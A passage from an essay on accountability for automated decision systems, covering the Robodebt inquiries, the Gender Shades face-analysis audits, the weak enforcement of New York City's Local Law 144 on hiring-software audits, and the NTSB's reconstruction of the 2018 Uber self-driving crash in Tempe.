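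The hierarchical strategy achieved much less. The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison for not ensuring that the departments developed the legal changes he had agreed to. AAP, a news agency, reported that the National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed his failure to see that their advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The departments' failings therefore helped to excuse a minister who was supposed to answer for his department. It was also unclear which department was responsible. The Royal Commission described a "chasm" between the two, according to the Goulburn Post, and thought this confusion had helped the scheme to survive.

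Nobody seriously tried the collective strategy, which would have been unjust because it would have treated Pulford and Wilson alike. The emails of February 2017 show that Pulford twice said the Ombudsman should receive the 2014 advice, and that Wilson approved the reply without it.

That leaves the individual strategy, and the explanation of 1 March 2017 shows how much work it takes. The official who drafted it had no personal knowledge of the events of 2015. He first wrote that it was "unclear" whether Social Services had misunderstood the scheme or Human Services had changed it. His superior, Catherine Halbert, had taken over the subject just before Christmas and relied on what a former member of the team could reconstruct. She replied that she thought both things had happened. A third official changed this to a plain statement that Human Services had made adjustments, and said she hoped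 she hadn't "broken" the text, which Wilson approved after changing one word.

A false statement had passed through at least four people, most of whom were repeating someone else's guess. The Royal Commission found that both Halbert and Wilson had known it was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, with more evidence, cleared Halbert and found against Wilson alone. Thompson is right that responsibility can often be traced through an organisation, but here it took nine years and two inquiries, which disagreed about Halbert.

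### Whether this was accountability

The government that set up the Royal Commission thinks the process has achieved its purpose. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek said in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the investigations were complete, that the government had accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, and that it would table the sealed chapter. In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), Kylie Kilgour, who led the investigation, stressed that the public could now see the evidence and reasoning on each of the six. A good deal supports this view. Senior officials had to explain their conduct under questioning to a body that judged and named them, and Bovens counts public disgrace as a consequence.

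Almost five years after the court ruling, ACOSS, the national council of welfare organisations, had already called the result shameful because no minister had faced a penalty and there was no compensation scheme. The later second class action settlement partly answers the complaint about money, but neither it nor the findings of 2026 addressed the complaint about ministers. AAP's headline on the outcome quoted a victim who found it "grossly disappointing".

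The critics have the better case on the conduct that did most of the harm, which was running an unlawful scheme for years after lawyers had advised against it. No individual has faced more than criticism for that. Wilson was held accountable for the narrower matter of misleading the Ombudsman, and Withnell for misleading his colleagues. Even those verdicts came nine and eleven years late, when they could no longer protect anyone who received a bill.

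Some of the reforms would make a repetition harder. The Royal Commission proposed that heads of departments have a statutory duty to ensure that their staff do their best to help the Ombudsman. It also proposed that each department's lawyers oversee its replies to the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of its dealings with departments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has since carried out the recommendations on dealings with the Ombudsman. Under the duty to help, the head of a department must at least answer for a missing document. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider having a body audit automated decisions for their technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use. That list does not include lawfulness, which Glenn's review had left open while looking closely at accuracy and ease of use. None of these proposals would have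 obliged Glenn to publish his staff's doubts.

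## Gender Shades: a public audit with no legal force

In the Robodebt case, an official reviewer with legal powers left an unlawful scheme running. The Gender Shades audit of 2018 had no legal force, yet all three companies whose products it examined released better versions within about six months of learning the results. It is the strongest evidence so far that an evaluation can change a company's conduct without a regulator or court enforcing its findings.

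### The audit

Gender classification software takes a photograph of a face and labels it male or female. This is simpler than face recognition, which tries to identify the person. In 2017 several companies sold gender classification online as part of a bundle of face analysis services that other firms could build into their own products.

Existing test sets gave a poor idea of how well facial analysis programs worked. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in a test set the US government released in 2015, so a program could mislabel a third of them and lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

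For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They wanted parliaments with many women and populations at opposite ends of the skin colour range. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale of six skin types, and the researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". About 45% of the people were women and 46% had darker skin.

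In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their large market shares. They added Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each tended to do better on their own populations. These are the shares of faces that each service mislabelled:

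| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's service misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would have misclassified about half of each group. Skin colour alone does not explain the pattern, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones.

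The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were sharp and evenly lit and included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. On these, Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on anyone else.

The researchers then followed a practice from computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw warns the manufacturer before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three companies. Gebru, a co-author, worked at Microsoft's research arm, so the audit was not wholly independent of the companies. But the researchers had used the services only as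 any paying customer could, and another team could have repeated the test.

### The follow-up

*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) retested the three services with the same portraits on 21 August 2018. It also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named: Amazon, whose face recognition product some US police forces were using, and Kairos, a small company that had taken a public interest in the first audit.

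| Company | Named in 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Their results in August 2018 were much like those of the companies Gender Shades had named in the spring of 2017.

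Nobody had run Amazon's or Kairos's software on these portraits in 2017, so all five companies might have been improving for reasons unrelated to the audit. For Amazon, at least, this is hard to believe. IBM improved the least of the named companies on darker-skinned women, by 17.7 percentage points. If Amazon had improved by as much, its error rate would have started at 49%, about as bad as tossing a coin. Kairos's would have started at 40%, which is poor but possible.

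It is harder to say that public naming made the companies act. The three companies also got a private warning and a precise diagnosis, and each could see its competitors' results in the same table. IBM released its new version 66 days after the warning and two weeks after the New York Times article. Two weeks is very little time to retrain and release a commercial product, so IBM probably began while the results were still private, though it must have expected them to become public.

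Kairos is some evidence that awareness alone was not enough. Its chief executive had read the study and written about it in the press, yet its software still mislabelled more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women. But Kairos is one small company, and the researchers had not picked the unnamed companies at random. To isolate the effect of naming, they would have had to warn a group of companies privately and then publicly name a random selection of them.

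It is also unclear what exactly improved. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company, but their paper described the set well enough for others to rebuild it, and IBM tested its new version on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. A regulator with investigative powers could have demanded to know how many faces this left out.

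Better gender classification also did not mean better face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms from across the industry. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

To get more varied training data, IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people in the pictures had never agreed to their use for face recognition. The audit measured only errors, so a company could improve its results by treating the same public worse in another way.

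### Whether the public was a forum

Publicity might qualify as accountability under Bovens's loose definition, which counts journalists as a forum and a damaged reputation as a consequence. Microsoft's and IBM's reputations suffered, and both companies published explanations that referred to the study.

The weak point is the obligation, because no company had to answer to anyone. How much each company said had little to do with how much it fixed. Face++ said almost nothing in the English-language press (it may have said more in China), yet its error rate on darker-skinned women fell the most, by 30 percentage points. Kairos gave a frank public account while its error rate was still high. If the press and public had been a forum in the full sense, Face++ would have had to explain why it sold the earlier version, and someone would have judged the explanation.

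Buolamwini and Gebru used the word differently, defining accountability in this field as reporting how well a system performs on each group and actively working to close the gaps. That is close to what Bovens calls accountability as a virtue, and by that standard Microsoft did well. Buolamwini and Gebru added that accountability should also include mechanisms for redress, which they did not examine. Metcalf and colleagues think the word has no meaning without a formal method for affected people to demand changes. A woman whom IBM's software had mislabelled had no such method before or after the audit.

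Kun insists that accountability requires a sanction, but still lists publicising an audit as one way for campaigners to hold developers accountable. That works only if bad publicity is itself a sanction. The harm it does varies a great deal, and is probably greater for a company that sells to large, cautious businesses than for one whose customers don't read the coverage.

Publicity can also work by alerting someone with more power. *Media and public accountability*, a study of public sector organisations, distinguishes four roles for the media: prompting an organisation to reflect on its behaviour, triggering formal accountability, amplifying it, and acting as an informal forum. The improvements of 2018 best fit the first role. The media's second role, triggering formal accountability, came later, when Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the audit in letters to the Federal Trade Commission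 (FTC), the FBI and the federal agency that polices workplace discrimination.

Companies outside the audit could carry on as before. The American Civil Liberties Union separately tested Amazon's product in 2018, and Amazon replied that life would be much worse if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it. When the follow-up audit named Amazon in January 2019, the company disputed the findings. Publicity put pressure on Amazon too, but nobody could require it to respond as Microsoft had.

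### Moratoria, Rite Aid and the police

The error rates from 2017 and 2018 no longer describe any current product. Debate has shifted from gender labels to the use of face recognition by police and shops. In June 2020, during mass protests over racism and policing, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. The audit had helped make the case against the technology, but the companies acted more than two years after it and within days of one another, so the protests were surely the immediate cause. Each company also set the terms of its own promise and could withdraw it.

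Unlike Gender Shades, the FTC's order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, was legally binding. The commission alleged in December 2023 that Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters, without first checking its accuracy. It also alleged that staff had followed or accused innocent customers, and that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It held the company accountable for its decision to deploy the software, but did not bind the firms that had built it.

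Police forces could still buy from other suppliers. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match, sued in 2021 with the ACLU's support. Metcalf and colleagues observe that he could demand a change in the system only because it had injured him personally, even though the cause was data about a whole population. The city settled in June 2024 and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so it still binds Detroit in 2026.

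Elsewhere in the United States, rules vary by city and state. By the start of 2025, about fifteen states limited police use of face recognition in some way, and some cities had banned it. Police do not always follow local rules. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras for two years, despite a city ordinance that restricted such searches.

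### Which audits lead to anything

Few academic audits have had effects as visible as those of Gender Shades. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared 341 academic studies published at computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, including some about auditing itself, with the work of journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They searched audit reports and news stories for impact, which they defined broadly as any change in the system, its owner or the surrounding institutions that followed directly from an audit. Even press coverage of a neglected harm could count.

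The impact of the academic work was still often unclear. Most of these researchers aimed to publish and rarely demanded change. Among studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 14% used the word "accountability" in their abstracts, while about a third mentioned bias.

Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists had the most effect. Investigations by the American newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup contributed to the end of a liver transplant algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients. They also contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. Campaign groups and their lawyers were also effective. The ACLU won an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, and Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped to overturn an algorithm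 that had graded school-leaving exams. The UK's data protection regulator, which could impose penalties itself, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

This ranking deserves some caution because the review sampled its sources unevenly. The reviewers gathered hundreds of academic studies, but for journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets, and for campaign groups six well-known organisations. The sample therefore contained many obscure conference papers but was unlikely to include obscure newspaper investigations that changed nothing. As a result, the review is better evidence of what successful audits looked like than of how often each kind succeeds.

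In the successful audits, the auditors tended to name a particular target and say what it should do. They chose harms that mattered to identifiable people, often worked with those people, and put effort into telling the public and the authorities what they had found. Birhane and colleagues think these choices matter more than the technical details of the test or whether the audit happens before or after release. Gender Shades fits much of this description, though its researchers had no formal tie to the people the software misjudged. In the Idaho, Facebook and TikTok cases, a court or government body turned the finding into an obligation. Gender Shades got its first results without one, perhaps because the companies could fix the fault fairly cheaply and then sell a better product, an incentive that was absent in the case of Idaho's welfare cuts.

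Audits that companies pay for had the least visible effect, partly because much of the work is confidential. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned one from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope. Critics found the audit too general to support any specific demand, and accused HireVue of misrepresenting it. HireVue did say it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the FTC.

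## New York City's Local Law 144: a compulsory audit of hiring software

Buolamwini and Gebru tested face analysis software on their own initiative, and the companies chose how to respond. New York City made testing compulsory for some hiring software in 2021. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from screening job applicants with certain programs unless an outsider has tested the program for bias within the past year and the results are public. No government had previously required such audits of commercial algorithms. The employer still decides how to respond to the results, and the law does not stop it from using a program, however badly the program does in the test.

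### What an employer has to do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or a promotion, such as a program that ranks CVs or grades recorded interviews. An employer or employment agency may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the software and which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can usually refuse.

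The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced the law since July 2023. The rules require the auditor to calculate an "impact ratio" for each group of applicants. This is the share of the group that the software selects, divided by the highest such share for any group.

Suppose a retailer's software screens 200 men and 200 women and selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6, and the men's is 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for the 14 combinations of race and sex, so a complete audit contains up to 23 ratios. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants.

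US federal agencies use a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", under which they generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group whether or not anyone intended it. The retailer's software passed 60 women and would have had to pass 80 to reach that ratio. An employer may be able to justify a low ratio by showing that the test measures something the job requires, and a high ratio does not rule out discrimination.

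Local Law 144 does not set this threshold or any other. It requires employers to have the software tested and to publish the results. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, confirms that employers need not take "any specific actions based on the results". The retailer can publish its 0.6 and keep screening women with the same program. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, as DCWP reminds employers, but somebody has to bring a case under them.

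### Who has to answer, and for what

The employer is liable if the audit, the published summary or the notice is missing. A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of it could cost about $547,500. Missing notices are counted separately. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order an employer to comply.

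DCWP says the vendor that created the software is not responsible for having it audited. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to have their headquarters there. But most employers rent their software, and the vendor often holds the data that an auditor needs.

The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, sell or use the program. Almost anyone else can do the audit. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The client chooses and pays the auditor, and the statute sets no penalty for a careless audit.

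In Bovens's terms, the employer is the actor and DCWP the forum. The employer answers to DCWP for using software without an audit or without telling people, but not for using software that discriminates. DCWP passes complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP therefore enforces publication of the ratio but has no say over whether the ratio is acceptable, and the bodies that could punish discrimination have to find the ratio for themselves. Bovens's third condition, a duty to explain and justify, is missing, so nobody at the retailer has to give a reason for the 0.6.

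### Employers who decide that the law does not cover them

Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how much weight it gives the software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules cover an employer that relies on the software's output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds.

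Suppose two banks rent the same program for ranking applicants. The first gives the ranking half the weight in its decisions and interviews and references a quarter each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally, so it needs no audit. Applicants can't see these weights, and the second bank may never have written them down. Each bank judges for itself whether the law covers it and doesn't have to report its conclusion to anyone.

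Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the test of whether the software "substantially assists" a decision, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. DCWP kept the test, as industry wanted.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. In autumn 2023, they had 155 students at Cornell University act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of them companies that had hired Cornell graduates. A student spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 with jobs open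 in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The study found no audit for 95% of the employers, but it can't show that they were all breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have bought an audit and hidden it, or posted it where a half-hour search would miss it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its software was not the kind the law covers.

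The count of notices is probably too low, because employers may email notices to applicants and the students did not apply for any jobs. The count of audits is more reliable, since employers have to post them on their websites. DCWP is still in a worse position than the inspectorate in the triage example, which at least knew that the hospital had to send it a letter.

An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason not to publish it. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while withholding it risks only the city's fine. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers advise clients to accept the fine, because a federal case can cost far more. But in one case they cite, a tutoring company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software had rejected older applicants. A year of maximum fines under Local Law 144 would exceed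 that, so the fines are large enough to matter to an employer that expects to pay them.

The threat of federal enforcement has also receded since they wrote, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal outcomes. Private lawsuits are still possible, such as the one against Workday, a hiring software company.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide audits. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it might simply have stopped using the software. Of the 386 impact ratios they counted in the audits that remained public, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors had said in the interviews that many hiring programs, perhaps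 most, fail the four-fifths rule. These were the impressions of a few people who sell audits, but they are hard to reconcile with the public ratios unless employers keep the worst results private.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected every audit the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team, which included ACLU staff, spent hundreds of hours searching because the city keeps no central collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

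In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. That figure is a share of audits, whereas the nine in 386 is a share of individual ratios. An audit can contain 23 ratios, so a fairly small number of low ones can be spread over many audits. Gerchick and colleagues also had a later and much larger collection. All the low ratios in it concerned race, either alone or combined with sex.

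Many of the higher ratios are uncertain too, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Asian, and 50% of applicants in the group with the highest selection rate. The published ratio for Asian applicants is 0.45 divided by 0.50, or 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Asian and the software rejected every one, the true rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the software selected all 50, the rate would be 95 out of 150, and the ratio to the same group would be about 1.27. If the software selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

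Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range wherever the audits disclosed enough, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants the software selected, but the rules don't require this. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

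Another weakness is the use of the median for programs that give scores. Suppose 260 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.92, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and they are 35 men and 15 women, the women's ratio at the cutoff that affects applicants' chances is 0.43. The published audit doesn't have to include that figure.

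It can also be hard to tell whose applicants an audit describes. The rules let employers that use the same program pool their data, and audits of HireVue's interview software posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers seemed to share some of their results, so a reader of JetBlue's audit would learn little about how JetBlue treats its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, as they did in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which gives no information about the software.

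Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked as auditors under the law or knew it well. Interviewees repeatedly had trouble getting data from vendors. One called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party", and others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers. The same interviewee noted that the rules barely specify which data to use, so a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules forbid inferring applicants' race or sex, but auditors reported that people in the trade did so anyway, using names. One client with no data on gender had assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is split roughly that way.

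The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some advised clients on how to improve their results, while others thought that giving advice compromised an auditor's independence. Some employers had their own staff do early audits, on the theory that a different department counted as an outsider. Thompson's problem of many hands arises here even before anything has gone wrong. The employer must have the software audited but often lacks the data, which the vendor holds without being responsible for the audit. The auditor therefore depends on both to cooperate.

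### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcer

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP had mostly waited for complaints. Only two arrived in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's article. To complain, an applicant has to know that an employer used such software and that the law covered it, and then has to reach the right office. The Comptroller's staff tested this last step by making 12 calls to 311, the city's information line, and only three reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the line told one caller to take the complaint to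 the employer that had supposedly broken the law. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and did about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the specialists available in the city's technology office. It had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so its review covered only employers that had published something.

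DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The agency enforces many different laws, so its claim about resources is plausible. DCWP's *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022), the rule that set the penalties for Local Law 144, also covered foie gras and cinema captions. Its claim about evidence is much weaker, because null compliance makes violations of this law nearly invisible from outside. An agency that waits for outsiders to report violations will therefore see few, however many there are.

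DCWP fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. These refusals probably matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints achieves little when DCWP receives one a year. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP had this power, and the statute does not mention complaints, so DCWP appears to have chosen to rely on them.

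Metcalf and colleagues argued that a forum must itself answer to someone, and in this case DCWP answered to the Comptroller. It had to hand over records, answer questions and respond in writing to published findings, though the Comptroller could only recommend changes. As far as the public can tell, no employer has had to give nearly as full an account of its hiring software under Local Law 144.

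DCWP has since become much more aggressive in other areas. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the FTC, took over in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment with more than $2.2 million in civil penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. The article also covers delivery workers' pay, hidden charges and subscriptions, but not Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect even tougher enforcement because the agency had gained money and staff.

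None of this had visibly affected hiring software by early December 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote, and no fine appears to have become public since. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's staff found that enforcement actions were "rare" and that nobody followed up to make sure employers had fixed the problem.

It is unclear whether DCWP amended its rules in 2026. In August, its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still carried a notice that enforcement would begin on 5 July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

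### The case for the law

Defenders of the law can point out that before 2023 the public knew very little about how commercial hiring programs treated different groups. Although the audits are patchy, Gerchick and colleagues compiled 116 of them into an open dataset, and the Comptroller could check DCWP's work only because employers had posted material to review.

The law also created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms, and some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought their work had changed their clients. One said an audit gave a company a single document about its software and a vocabulary for discussing it. The same interviewee said clients who received bad results went through something like the stages of grief, first claiming they must have sent the wrong data. Another called the law the "first pancake", which always comes out badly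 but has to be made before the others. The interviewees earn their living from the law, and two said advising companies paid better than auditing them. But most also thought the law ineffective, which makes their praise more believable.

Some employers stopped using the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it used such programs elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, employment lawyer Michael Schulman described clients who had done much the same. As with the improvements after Gender Shades, no fine forced this change. The effect on applicants is less clear. Schulman's clients worried that without the software they would go back to recruiting through alumni associations and word of mouth, which the law doesn't require anyone to audit. Outsiders also can't tell whether an employer dropped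 a biased program or dropped a fair one to save the cost of an audit.

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any program that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with DCWP before using the software. With both changes, DCWP could fine an employer for using a ranking program with no registered audit, without having to establish how the employer made its decisions. The retailer with a ratio of 0.6 could still register its audit and keep using the software, unless the council also set a minimum ratio.

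## The Uber crash in Tempe: an investigation without power to punish

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency responsible for investigating transport accidents, examined the crash. Unlike New York's enforcement agency, which seldom learned how an employer used its hiring software, the NTSB obtained the car's detailed records, questioned the people involved and published its conclusions. But it could not punish anyone, and the law barred the use of its conclusions in any lawsuit for damages.

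### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal for that type of object, such as following a lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as standing still.

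The radar first picked up Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away and the car was doing 44 mph. These are the labels and predictions that followed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Standing still or along the left lane |
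| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

A few successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software kept discarding them. When it kept one classification long enough to build a new history of her positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her on the right, but by 1.2 seconds she was in that path too.

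The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. But Uber's training department expected jaywalkers, and had trainee drivers practise on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated them. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

### Why the car did not brake

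With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do whenever avoiding a crash would take harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

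After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Braking couldn't prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car had already slowed a little for a right turn, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her. The software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7, so it needed 1.4 seconds to brake as hard as Uber allowed. The car had already lost far more time, tracking her for 4.4 seconds without recognising the danger.

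The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority.

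### The driver, the company and the state

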